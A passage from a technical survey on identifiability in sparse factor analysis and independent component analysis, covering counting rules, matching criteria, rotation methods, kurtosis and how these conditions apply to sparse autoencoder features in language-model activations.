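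The tie breaks if there are more variables of one kind. With four copies of each pure row and three of each mixed row, the L1 loss is 16.5 for the true loadings and 17.3 after the turn, so minimizing it selects the true axes. If the mixed variables were in the majority, it would select the wrong ones. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore explicitly assumes that, for each factor, the variables that load only on it outnumber every cluster of mixed variables that point in nearly the same direction.

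Ties like this also show that Thurstone's list is not quite sufficient to select one rotation. Adding a third factor with twenty variables of its own to the example above gives 32 variables. Every variable then has a zero loading, each pair of factors has several variables that load on one and not the other, and only six variables load on both of the first two factors. But turning those two factors by 45 degrees still gives equally sparse loadings. The plots would reveal the problem, because the first two factors produce four streaks instead of two.

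### The 3579 counting rule

Everything so far assumes that we know ΛΛᵀ. Zeros can make this assumption fail, as they did when the second factor affected only two variables. The 3579 counting rule checks for this problem using only the positions of the zeros. It requires any one column to have at least three nonzero rows, any two columns together at least five, any three at least seven, and in general any q columns at least 2q + 1.

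Sato showed in 1992 that the row-deletion condition holds only if the loadings satisfy this rule. *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* proves a converse: if a pattern of zeros satisfies the rule, row deletion holds for almost all values of the nonzero loadings. An exception occurs when five variables all load on two factors and each has equal loadings on both. The pattern satisfies the rule, but Λ has rank one, so row deletion fails.

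With r factors there are 2ʳ − 1 groups of columns to check, which is over a billion for 30 factors. The paper avoids checking each group by drawing the pattern as a bipartite graph, with one node for each factor, one for each variable, and an edge wherever a loading is nonzero. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that touches every edge. Each factor node has weight 2r + 1 and each variable node has weight r. The factor nodes together form a cover of weight r(2r + 1), and the counting rule holds exactly when no cover has a smaller total weight. This works because q factor nodes have total weight q(2r + 1) = 2qr + q. If their columns have only 2q nonzero rows between them, we can replace those factor nodes in the cover with the 2q matching variable nodes, which have total weight 2qr.

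In the five-variable example, r is 2, so each factor node has weight 5, each variable node has weight 2 and the threshold is 10. The second factor affects only variables 4 and 5. Covering the graph with factor 1 and these two variables gives a total weight of 5 + 2 + 2 = 9, which is below the threshold, so the pattern fails. With the sixth variable restored, the second factor affects three variables, so the same approach gives 11. The minimum is then 10, so the pattern passes. Finding the minimum-weight cover is a standard network-flow problem that can be solved in time polynomial in the number of variables and factors.

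The paper applies the rule to weekly returns of 17 currencies against the euro. Its Bayesian method draws many candidate loading matrices. Discarding the draws that break the rule lowered the average estimated number of factors by 0.6 to 1.1 without significantly affecting predictions. This fits the earlier observation that relabeled noise can be mistaken for a factor.

The counting rule concerns only the separation of shared variance from noise, so it does not fix the rotation. A pattern made entirely of nonzero loadings can pass it. It is also not a necessary condition for that separation, as this pattern with three factors shows:

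| Variable | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ₁₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | λ₂₁ | λ₂₂ | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | λ₃₂ | λ₃₃ |
| 4 | λ₄₁ | 0 | λ₄₃ |
| 5 | 0 | λ₅₂ | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | λ₆₃ |

Three columns need seven nonzero rows, and there are only six. But variables 1, 2 and 4 still determine the first column. Any two of them share only factor 1, so λ₁₁² = ω₁₂ω₁₄/ω₂₄. In the same way, variables 2, 3 and 5 determine the second column, and variables 3, 4 and 6 determine the third.

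### The matching criterion

*Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of calculation into a general procedure. It assumes that the factors are independent and that we know where the zeros are. It solves for one factor at a time and can use smaller sets of variables than row deletion, which requires sets of r.

To solve for factor h, we look for a variable v that depends on h and on no other unsolved factor. We also need two separate sets of other variables, U and W, of equal size. A matching pairs each variable in U with one in W that shares an unsolved factor with it, using a different factor for every pair. The criterion has two main requirements:

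- A matching of U and W exists.
- No matching exists once we add v to both sets.

With the factors already solved set aside, the matrix of covariances between U and W has a nonzero determinant for almost all loadings because a matching exists. No matching exists after v is added, so the enlarged matrix has determinant zero. Its only unknown is λ²ᵥₕ, so setting the determinant to zero gives a linear equation for λ²ᵥₕ. Dividing the remaining covariances of v by λᵥₕ then gives the rest of the column. When U and W have one variable each, the equation reduces to the familiar ratio of three covariances.

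A textbook data set by Harman, with five socio-economic variables, illustrates the procedure. An earlier analysis found that variables 1 and 3 depend only on the first factor, variable 2 only on the second, and variables 4 and 5 on both. Variables 1, 3 and 4 give λ₁₁² = ω₁₃ω₁₄/ω₃₄, and from λ₁₁ we obtain the whole first column. The covariance of variables 4 and 5 mixes both factors, since ω₄₅ = λ₄₁λ₅₁ + λ₄₂λ₅₂, but we now know the first product and can subtract it. This gives

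λ₂₂² = ω₂₄ω₂₅ / (ω₄₅ − λ₄₁λ₅₁).

Each step yields a square, so the sign of each column remains undetermined. The known pattern of zeros distinguishes the columns, so their order is fixed.

The matching criterion covers every triangular pattern that the row-deletion condition covers, and others. Sturma and colleagues listed the 562 patterns with up to seven variables and three factors that can be rearranged into triangular form. Using exact algebra, they found that 174 of them determine the loadings up to signs. Row deletion certifies 150 of these and the matching criterion certifies 172, so failing either test doesn't prove that the loadings are ambiguous. With up to nine variables and four factors, row deletion certifies 16,104 patterns, the matching criterion 20,951, and an extension of the matching criterion 21,568. The search is fast if we limit the size of U and W, but Sturma and colleagues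 conjecture that the problem without this limit is NP-complete, in which case an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist.

The criterion applies only to triangular patterns and, like the counting rule, depends on the pattern being right. The twelve-variable example with three copies of each row satisfies the matching criterion both before and after the 45-degree turn. Each pattern determines its own loadings up to signs, but we cannot tell from the data which pattern to use. Most loadings with either pattern would not have this ambiguity, because the mixed variables would point in many different directions and no rotation could put all of them on the axes. But researchers often write several similar test questions on purpose.

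### Anchor variables

Sometimes we can find part of the pattern in the covariances themselves. An anchor variable is one that depends on a single factor. In the original six-variable example, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the first factor and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on the second, every variable is an anchor. Suppose that the factors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariances of variables 1 and 2 with the others are then:

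| | Variable 3 | Variable 4 | Variable 5 | Variable 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Variable 2 | 0.42 | 0.315 | 0.21 | 0.175 |

The second row is 0.875 times the first because variables 1 and 2 respond to the same factor in the ratio 0.8 to 0.7. A researcher who knew nothing about the loadings could find the groups of variables with proportional covariances and count them to get the number of factors. But two mixed variables with loadings such as (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.3) would also have proportional covariances, so the argument requires that no such pair exists.

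Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, extended the use of anchors to nonlinear models. Their sparse variational autoencoder is a neural network that generates each variable from a few factors:

xⱼ = fⱼ(wⱼ ⊙ f) + εⱼ.

The vector wⱼ multiplies the factors f entry by entry, so a zero in position k prevents factor k from affecting variable j. Without the zeros, this model is far more ambiguous than a linear one because the function fⱼ can be nonlinear, so the network can undo any invertible transformation of the factors, including a nonlinear one.

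Moran and colleagues prove that two anchors per factor resolve the ambiguity, even if nobody knows in advance which variables are the anchors. The order of the factors and a separate invertible transformation of each one remain undetermined. We could learn that a coordinate tracks only verbal ability, but not what scale it uses.

Their theorem allows Gaussian factors to correlate, but two anchors for the same factor must have the same average response to it, and each factor's variance must be larger than its covariance with any other factor. If every news article about sport also discussed politics and vice versa, sport words would correlate as strongly with politics words as with other sport words, and the two topics would be indistinguishable.

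In a simulation with seven variables and two factors, Moran and colleagues set the correlation between factors at 0.6 and let the network use up to five factors. The network set the three unnecessary columns to zero and recovered the two real factors. An ordinary variational autoencoder recovered only one of them fairly well. When they varied the correlation, recovery declined only once it exceeded 0.4.

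*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. The two anchors may respond by different multiples of the same strictly increasing or decreasing function, and the factors need not be Gaussian. The theorem also identifies the number of factors, the positions of all the zeros and the noise variances. This result is stronger, but it assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. The software uses a prior that favours zeros rather than looking for anchors. In their tests, this prior worked better than fixing the anchors directly. Moran and colleagues likewise give no guarantee that training finds the right solution.

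Anchors also require each variable to mean the same thing in every observation. The tenth gene in a data set is the same gene for every patient, but the tenth pixel can show something different in each photograph.

### What correlated factors change

Psychologists often expect abilities to correlate. A rotation method that allows this, called an oblique rotation, can tilt each axis separately. There are then r(r − 1) free parameters, twice as many as for an ordinary rotation. The results above handle this in different ways:

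| Condition | Must we know the zeros? | What becomes unique | For which loadings? | May factors correlate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simple structure, with L1 or Lᵖ rotation | No | Λ up to signed permutation, given the shared covariance | All of full rank | Yes |
| 3579 counting rule | Yes | Noise variances and shared covariance | Almost all | Yes |
| Matching criterion | Yes | Noise variances, and Λ up to column signs | Almost all | No |
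| Two anchors per factor, in Moran and Krishnan's theorem | No | Positions of the zeros, and each factor up to order and its own transformation | Those without parallel mixed variables or certain cancellations | Yes |

The counting rule still works with correlated factors because correlations between linearly independent factors don't alter the ranks on which row deletion depends.

For rotation, the extra freedom can be harmful once some variables load on several factors. Liu and colleagues give an example with two uncorrelated factors and seven variables:

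| Variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Factor 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.11 |

If we keep the factors uncorrelated, these loadings minimize the L1 loss. But if we tilt factor 2 towards factor 1 by a small angle of t radians, factor 2 contains a little of factor 1, so each variable's loading on factor 1 falls by about t times its loading on factor 2. The loadings of variables 2 and 4 on factor 1 move away from zero, which adds (0.27 + 1.04)t = 1.31t to the loss. The positive loadings of variables 5, 6 and 7 shrink, which reduces the loss by (0.15 + 1.29 + 0.11)t = 1.55t. The reduction is larger, so tilting the axis lowers the L1 loss even though it removes two of the four zeros.

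With p = 0.5, the true loadings do minimize the loss. Moving variable 4 away from zero now adds √(1.04t) to the loss, which for small t is much larger than any reduction proportional to t. However, the Lᵖ loss with p below 1 has many local minima and is harder to minimize. Liu and colleagues found that L1 usually gave similar results in simulations and on real data. They recommend starting with L1 and using a smaller p as a check.

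### Bias in rotated loadings

Cui and colleagues argue that most traditional rotation methods fail to recover the true loadings even with unlimited data. They criticize smooth criteria such as varimax, whose value barely changes when a loading moves slightly away from zero.

For example, we can add a seventh variable with loadings (1, 0.5) to three variables with loadings (1, 0) and three with loadings (0, 1). Turning the axes slightly towards the new variable makes its two loadings more unequal, which increases the varimax criterion in proportion to the angle. The other six variables reduce the criterion only in proportion to the square of the angle, so a small enough turn always increases it overall. The criterion is highest at a turn of 3.2 degrees, which changes the six zeros to about ±0.06 and the loading of 0.5 to 0.44. If the factors are uncorrelated, the L1 loss is still lowest at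 the true axes, because moving the six loadings away from zero increases the loss in proportion to the angle.

An error of 0.06 hardly affects the interpretation of the factors, but it matters for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests because adding more students does not reduce it. With 10,000 students, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.01, so a test based on that error alone would wrongly reject a loading of zero. Rohe and Zeng proved that, under their assumptions, the error of varimax does shrink to zero as the number of variables grows, but Cui and colleagues point out that the proven rate is slower than that of ordinary estimation error. They also show that the L1 loss can be biased.

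Their remedy, Folomin, uses a loss with a sharp point at zero that becomes flat beyond a threshold. The sharp point keeps true zeros at zero. Because of the flat part, shrinking a large loading does not lower the loss. It does lower the L1 loss, which is why L1 failed in the seven-variable example of Liu and colleagues. If pure variables are sufficiently common and the threshold lies below the smallest nonzero loading, the true loadings are a strict local minimum of the Folomin loss, whether or not the factors correlate. As the numbers of people and variables both grow, the estimated loadings become as accurate as if someone had observed the factors directly.

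A local minimum is useful only if the search begins near it. When factors may correlate, a bad start can also make two of them collapse into nearly the same direction. Folomin therefore begins by grouping variables that appear to measure the same thing, and takes the r largest groups as the pure ones. If mixed variables form the largest groups, it begins from the wrong axes. The theory behind the threshold also assumes that every loading is either exactly zero or clearly different from zero. If a mathematics test requires a little verbal skill, its small verbal loading is real, and a method that pushes it to zero introduces an error.

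## How non-Gaussian factors select one rotation

Zeros in the loadings can identify the axes even if the factors are Gaussian. If the factors are not Gaussian, their distribution can also identify the axes. Suppose that verbal and mathematical ability are independent and that each is spread evenly over the same range. A plot of the students fills a square whose sides are parallel to the two ability axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and the new coordinates are not independent, because a student at the extreme of one must be in the middle of the other.

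### Maxwell's theorem

In an 1860 paper on the motion of gas molecules, James Clerk Maxwell showed that if a random vector has independent coordinates and rotation never changes its distribution, then the coordinates are Gaussian with equal variances. If independent factors have any other distribution, at least some rotations must therefore change it.

This is not yet enough to select one rotation, since some particular angle might still produce a second set of independent factors. For two factors with smooth, positive densities, a short argument rules this out. It uses a fact on which *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* also builds its proof: coordinates are independent exactly when the matrix of second derivatives of the log density is diagonal everywhere. The log density of two independent factors is g₁(f₁) + g₂(f₂), so its mixed second derivative is zero.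 After a rotation by an angle α, the mixed derivative is

sin α cos α [g₂″(f₂) − g₁″(f₁)].

Unless α is a multiple of 90 degrees, this is zero everywhere only if the two second derivatives are always equal. One depends only on f₁ and the other only on f₂, so both must equal the same constant. The log densities are then quadratic, so both factors are Gaussian.

### Independent component analysis

By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of 1953, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian (Wang and Seigal, 2024, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*). The theorem covers any number of variables and doesn't require them to have densities.

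This applies to the rotated factors Pᵀf, which are each a weighted sum of the original factors. If the rotated factors are independent, a non-Gaussian factor can contribute to only one of them, so its row of P has a single nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. If at most one factor is Gaussian, this is true of at least r − 1 rows. The remaining row is perpendicular to the others, so it also has a single nonzero entry, and P is therefore a signed permutation.

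This is the uniqueness result behind independent component analysis (ICA), which *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) described as an extension of principal component analysis. Principal components are only uncorrelated, while ICA is used to find components that are independent. Its standard noiseless model is x = As, where the independent sources s correspond to the factors and the mixing matrix A to the loadings. A need not be orthogonal, but *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that one can first whiten the data, transforming them linearly so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. The whitened data then differ from the sources only by a rotation.

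Two Gaussian factors are enough to bring back some of the ambiguity, because we can rotate them into each other without making them dependent. But Wang and Seigal quote a theorem that, if no two columns of A are parallel, the columns for the non-Gaussian factors remain unique up to order and scale, no matter how many other factors are Gaussian.

Non-Gaussian factors can also help with variance identification. In the earlier five-variable example, the second factor affected only variables 4 and 5, so their covariance of 0.54 gave the product of the two loadings but not each loading separately. If the factor is not Gaussian, we can also use fourth cumulants, which are combinations of moments that are zero for Gaussian variables and add up over independent sources. The cumulant that includes variable 4 three times and variable 5 once is cλ₄³λ₅, where c is the factor's fourth cumulant. The one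 that includes each variable twice is cλ₄²λ₅². Noise contributes to neither because each noise term affects only one variable. If c is not zero, dividing the first cumulant by the second gives λ₄/λ₅ = 1.5, and combining this ratio with the product of 0.54 gives loadings of 0.9 and 0.6.

With limited data, factors that are almost Gaussian leave the rotation nearly as ambiguous as exactly Gaussian ones do. In *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg studied sources that are Gaussian apart from a small contamination by another distribution. Their results suggest that if the contamination shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, the data determine only AAᵀ, as in Gaussian factor analysis.

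### Mixtures look more Gaussian than their parts

To find the right rotation, most ICA methods look for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. Musil and Mareček (2024) explain in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* that, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables should be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

Kurtosis makes this precise. It is the fourth moment about the mean divided by the square of the variance, and excess kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3, the value for a Gaussian. Take a feature that is active with probability q, has a Gaussian value with mean zero and variance σ² when active, and is zero otherwise. Its variance is qσ² and its fourth moment is 3qσ⁴, so its kurtosis is

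3qσ⁴ / (qσ²)² = 3/q.

A feature that is active 10% of the time has kurtosis 30 and excess kurtosis 27. If several independent features of variance one are mixed using weights wᵢ whose squares sum to one, the excess kurtosis of the mixture is the sum of wᵢ⁴ times the excess kurtosis of each feature. In an equal mixture of two such features, each squared weight is 1/2 and each fourth power is 1/4, so the mixture has excess kurtosis 13.5, and the unmixed axes can be distinguished by their higher value of 27.

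| Direction | Sum of wᵢ⁴ | Excess kurtosis if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 27 |
| Equal mixture of 2 features | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Equal mixture of 10 features | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Equal mixture of 100 features | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Average random direction, 768 features in 768 dimensions | 0.004 | 0.11 |

The last row uses the width of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small. A random direction in d dimensions mixes a little of every feature, and the expected sum of the fourth powers of its coordinates is 3/(d + 2). When d is this large, almost every projection of the data looks Gaussian, even though every feature is far from Gaussian. Someone who examined only random directions could easily conclude that the activations have no preferred axes.

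### Varimax as statistical inference

The same calculation explains why varimax can recover real factors. Moran and Aragam (2026) note in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that rotating principal components with varimax was popular but had no theoretical justification until Rohe and Zeng supplied one. Rohe and Zeng apply varimax to the loadings, as in the previous section, and also to the factor values, such as the abilities of individual students.

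They first center the data and compute the principal components. If the factors are independent, these components are the whitened factors apart from an unknown rotation, so they retain the factors' heavy tails. Varimax then maximizes the sum of the fourth moments of the rotated components. Let O be the rotation that still separates a candidate solution from the true factors, and let ηᵢ be the kurtosis of factor i. The expected value of the varimax criterion is, up to a constant,

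3r + Σᵢ (ηᵢ − 3) Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ⁴.

The squared entries in each row of O sum to one, so the fourth powers of the entries sum to at most one, and they reach one only if the row has a single nonzero entry. If every factor is leptokurtic, every ηᵢ − 3 is positive, and the maximum occurs exactly when O is a signed permutation matrix.

Requiring factors to be leptokurtic is stricter than requiring them to be non-Gaussian. A fair coin has a kurtosis of 1, while an equal mixture of two independent fair coins has a kurtosis of 2. Varimax would therefore choose the mixture, although an ICA method with a different criterion could find the original coins. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 is leptokurtic only if the rarer value occurs less than about 21% of the time.

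Sparse factors easily meet the requirement. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable with four finite moments is leptokurtic if its probability of being zero is more than five sixths but less than one, however its nonzero values are distributed. They therefore interpret Thurstone's plots as an informal test for heavy tails, since rarely active, independent factors produce streaks of points from the origin. In a data set of 300,000 *New York Times* articles with a vocabulary of 102,660 words, plots of eight principal components showed such streaks at odd angles, and varimax aligned them with the axes.

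Here the zeros are in the factors, as in a sparse autoencoder. The GPT-2 autoencoders of Gerasimov and colleagues have 64 of 16,384 features active on each input, so the average feature is zero on 99.6% of inputs. If its active values were Gaussian, its kurtosis would be 768.

However, these zeros are in the code, not in the activations. The projection of an activation vector onto an atom is rarely exactly zero, because other active atoms usually overlap with it a little. Rohe and Zeng show that heavy tails can survive this interference. If a feature has variance one and kurtosis of at least 3(1 + ε)², it remains leptokurtic after we add any independent variable with variance below ε. For the feature that is active 10% of the time, ε can be as large as 2.16, so the interference can have twice the variance of the feature. But a leptokurtic direction can still be a mixture, as the equal mixture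 of two features showed.

### Heavy tails in language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to three language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected a million residual-stream activations and scaled each vector to length one to limit the influence of outliers. They then centered and whitened the vectors and ran FastICA, a standard algorithm that searches for the most non-Gaussian rotation. They measured non-Gaussianity with the log-cosh function, which grows much more slowly than a fourth power and so gives less weight to extreme values.

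They compared the excess kurtosis of the activations along ICA directions, the atoms of public sparse autoencoders, and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, the random directions were close to Gaussian, the atoms had clearly heavier tails, and the ICA directions had the heaviest. The ICA result is expected because ICA searches for such directions. The autoencoder result is more informative because autoencoder training does not directly reward kurtosis. It is consistent with activations being sums of rarely active features, but it doesn't show that the atoms are those features.

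Liu and Han also sampled 50 ICA components from each model and asked expert annotators to label them. The annotators inspected the text that activated a component most strongly, proposed a label, and tested it on prompts that should activate the component and prompts that should not. They gave 127 of the 150 components a high-confidence label and found no clear label for eight. A second annotator judged 121 of the 127 labels supported and the other six partly supported. But Liu and Han did not put random directions or autoencoder features through the same procedure, so these results don't show how much of this success is due to ICA.

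The kurtosis values of the sampled components allow a partial comparison. Six of the eight components without a clear label had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, while all but one of the 127 with high-confidence labels were above 2. Low values are also weaker evidence of non-Gaussian structure, because even in pure Gaussian noise with 2,048 dimensions and a million samples, a direction that points at one of the samples has an excess kurtosis of about 4.

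High kurtosis also does not mean that a component is important. Among the sampled components, a GPT-2 component for the word "after" had the highest kurtosis, 298, while one for video-game language had 31 and one in Gemma for discussions of immigration policy had 6.3. Components that needed more preceding text to activate tended to have lower kurtosis, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The formula 3/q may partly explain this, because it gives rarer features higher kurtosis. A feature for a single word can therefore have higher kurtosis than one for a broad topic that matters more to the model.

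If ICA and sparse autoencoders both recovered one complete set of true features, their directions should match. Liu and Han measured the cosine similarity between each ICA component and the nearest autoencoder atom, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Among the sampled GPT-2 components, the similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of roughly 0.15 to the nearest of 30,000 random atoms. The two methods therefore find related directions, but usually not the same ones.

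### Stability across runs

FastICA starts from a random rotation, so the uniqueness theorem does not guarantee that two runs will agree on real data. The stability checks in *ICA Lens* test whether the components stop changing within a single run, not whether separate runs agree. On GPT-2 Small, all components settled in 8 of the 12 layers, and at least 95% settled in another two. For layers that failed both tests, Liu and Han halved the number of components until a fit passed.

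Musil and Mareček applied ICA to the hidden states of Llama 3 models and report that every run gives a slightly different result. They add that if the researcher asks for more independent components than the data contain, some of the returned components will contain only noise. We expect these noise components to vary between runs, because Gaussian noise has no preferred axes.

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) tested agreement between ICA runs on embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. It fitted ICA from eight different starting points for each combination of model and data set. The component of main interest correlated strongly across the eight fits, and a summary statistic, the Gini coefficient, varied by about 1% or less. This is encouraging, but a single prominent component is probably among the easiest to find again.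 A fair comparison with sparse autoencoders would need to match all the components of one run with those of another, on the same language-model activations.

### More features than dimensions

Plain ICA looks for a rotation of a d-dimensional space, so it can return at most d components. If the activations contain more than d features, some components must be mixtures or some features must be missing.

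The earlier example of five features at the corners of a pentagon shows how badly kurtosis can fail here. Suppose the features are independent, equally strong and active 10% of the time, with Gaussian values when active. In any direction in the plane, the squared cosines of the angles to the five atoms sum to 5/2 and the fourth powers sum to 15/8. The excess kurtosis is therefore

27 × (15/8) / (5/2)² = 8.1

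in every direction, and kurtosis gives no reason to prefer the atoms to any other axes.

The full distribution still determines the atoms. Wang and Seigal cite a theorem for overcomplete ICA, where there are more sources than dimensions. For any finite number of sources, if none is Gaussian, A is identified up to the order and scale of its columns exactly when no two columns are parallel. In the pentagon example, however, no moment below the tenth varies with direction, and estimating a tenth moment reliably would take an enormous amount of data because the estimate depends almost entirely on rare extreme values.

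Wang and Seigal settle the remaining case, in which one source is Gaussian. For almost all mixing matrices, A is identified if there are at most d(d − 1)/2 sources, and it is not identified if there are more than d(d − 1)/2 + 1. For d = 512, d(d − 1)/2 is 130,816. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on 512 neurons has 131,072 atoms, which is slightly above both limits. Even above these limits, every column of A except the Gaussian source's remains unique.

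Up to the same limit on the number of sources, fourth cumulants and covariances are enough to recover almost any mixing matrix A, provided the non-Gaussian sources have nonzero fourth cumulants. The pentagon is far outside this guarantee, since two dimensions allow only two sources. The algorithm arranges the fourth cumulants in a four-way array and splits it into one term per non-Gaussian source, then uses the covariances to find the Gaussian column. Wang and Seigal tested it on synthetic data, image patches and protein measurements. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the array alone would have about 15 billion distinct entries. Liu and Han leave overcomplete ICA for language models to future work.

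All these theorems assume independent sources, but the features of real text may not be independent. Identifying the mixing matrix A also doesn't always identify the sources. If A has at most d columns and full rank, we can invert it and recover the sources. If it has more than d columns, each input gives d equations for more than d unknowns, so the sources are not uniquely determined. Suppose three atoms in a plane are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and we observe the activation vector (1, 1). The third feature alone could have produced it, or the first two together, or a combination of all three. Even if we know the dictionary exactly, we need another assumption to determine which features were active, such as that as few as possible were.

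## Which factor-analysis conditions carry over to neural activations

Having more atoms than dimensions makes the codes ambiguous and violates several of the conditions that statisticians derived from covariances, including the limit on the number of factors.

### More atoms than a covariance matrix can support

The residual streams of GPT-2 Small and of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, have 768 dimensions. For d = 768 the Ledermann bound is

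r ≤ ½(1,537 − √6,145) ≈ 729.3,

so it allows 729 factors. The 3579 counting rule allows only 383, because, as Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues note, no pattern of zeros satisfies it unless r ≤ (d − 1)/2. Autoencoders go far beyond both limits. For Pythia-160M, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, used dictionaries with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 atoms.

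A covariance matrix of 768 variables has 295,296 distinct entries, while the smallest of these dictionaries, with 4,096 atoms, has about 3.1 million, so there are roughly ten unknowns for every equation. The covariance matrix also can't be used to tell whether there are more than 768 atoms. If the codes are uncorrelated with variance one and there is no noise, the covariance matrix is DDᵀ. Multiplying each principal direction of the data by the standard deviation along it gives the columns of a square matrix B with BBᵀ = DDᵀ. These 768 perpendicular columns reproduce every variance and covariance exactly as well as the 4,096 atoms do. Evidence for more atoms has to come from properties of the distribution that covariances don't capture, such as heavy tails.

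If we know which loadings are zero, we can sometimes identify more factors than this limit allows. For example, nine variables in a 3 × 3 grid form 12 groups of three: the three rows, three columns and six diagonals (counting those that wrap around the edges). Each pair of variables belongs to exactly one group. If each group has its own independent factor that affects only those three variables, the covariance of any two variables is a single product of two loadings, and the usual ratio of three covariances gives every loading up to sign. Nine variables with independent noise are therefore enough to identify 12 factors, although the Ledermann bound for dense loadings is five.

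Covariances alone cannot identify an overcomplete dictionary D unless we already know that most of its entries are zero and which ones are. We would need a reason to expect those zeros.

### Coordinates of the residual stream

A zero in row i and column j of D means that atom j has no component along coordinate i. This is informative only if coordinate i measures something meaningful, such as performance on an arithmetic test. In the residual stream, the choice of coordinates is mostly arbitrary.

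Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, gave the argument in full. Take any orthogonal matrix Q. Replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream by QW_out, and every matrix W_in that reads from it by W_inQᵀ. The stream now carries Qx instead of x, but each block still receives the same input, because

(W_inQᵀ)(Qx) = W_in x.

Many transformers apply RMSNorm between blocks. It divides the vector by its length, which rotation does not change, so the new network still gives the same output as the old one for every input. RMSNorm often also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, but one can move those numbers into the next reading matrix before rotating.

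GPT-2 uses a different step, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this exception by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream, which makes any rotation possible again. They use this to compress models by rotating the stream onto its principal components and deleting the weakest ones.

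If we rotate a network in this way, the dictionary D becomes QD, while the codes and reconstruction error stay the same. An atom with a single nonzero coordinate typically becomes one with 768 nonzero entries, each about 0.04 in magnitude. One network can therefore have a sparse dictionary and the other a dense one, even though the two behave identically, and a rule that prefers zeros in D could select different features for each.

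The choice of coordinates does have some effect on the trained model. The popular optimizer Adam gives each parameter its own step size, based on its squared gradients. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains that squaring each entry separately is compatible with reordering coordinates and flipping their signs, but not with other rotations. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside the attention heads, which don't change the outputs. The copies stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that the residual stream also develops preferred coordinates, which researchers attribute to Adam.

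A coordinate that the optimizer treats differently doesn't have to represent anything, though. The coordinates also don't line up between networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared independently trained copies of Pythia-70m and found that the rotation from one residual stream to another was as far from the identity as a random rotation. A random reordering of meaningful coordinates would be about equally far, so this measurement doesn't settle whether the coordinates have meaning. But anyone who wants to put zeros in D for the residual stream still needs a reason to expect them there, and the architecture doesn't provide one.

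### Neurons as variables

Neurons are better candidates for meaningful variables. They are the hidden units of a transformer's MLP blocks, which read from the residual stream, apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and write the result back. Because of this function, we cannot rotate the neurons' inputs and undo the rotation afterward without changing the result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. We can reorder the neurons, and with ReLU also rescale them by positive numbers, but we cannot mix them without changing what the network computes.

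This gives neurons a special role in the network but doesn't necessarily make them interpretable. Bricken and colleagues turned to autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Recent work by Cammarata is more favorable to neurons. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how far the audit extends into weak activations and on what counts as one job.

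Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts. One is a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other is a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is a single concept, but an autoencoder might well have one feature for password tools and another for the Gospels, and the neuron would then have a nonzero loading on both. A neuron whose output is a single concept can therefore have several nonzero entries in its row of D.

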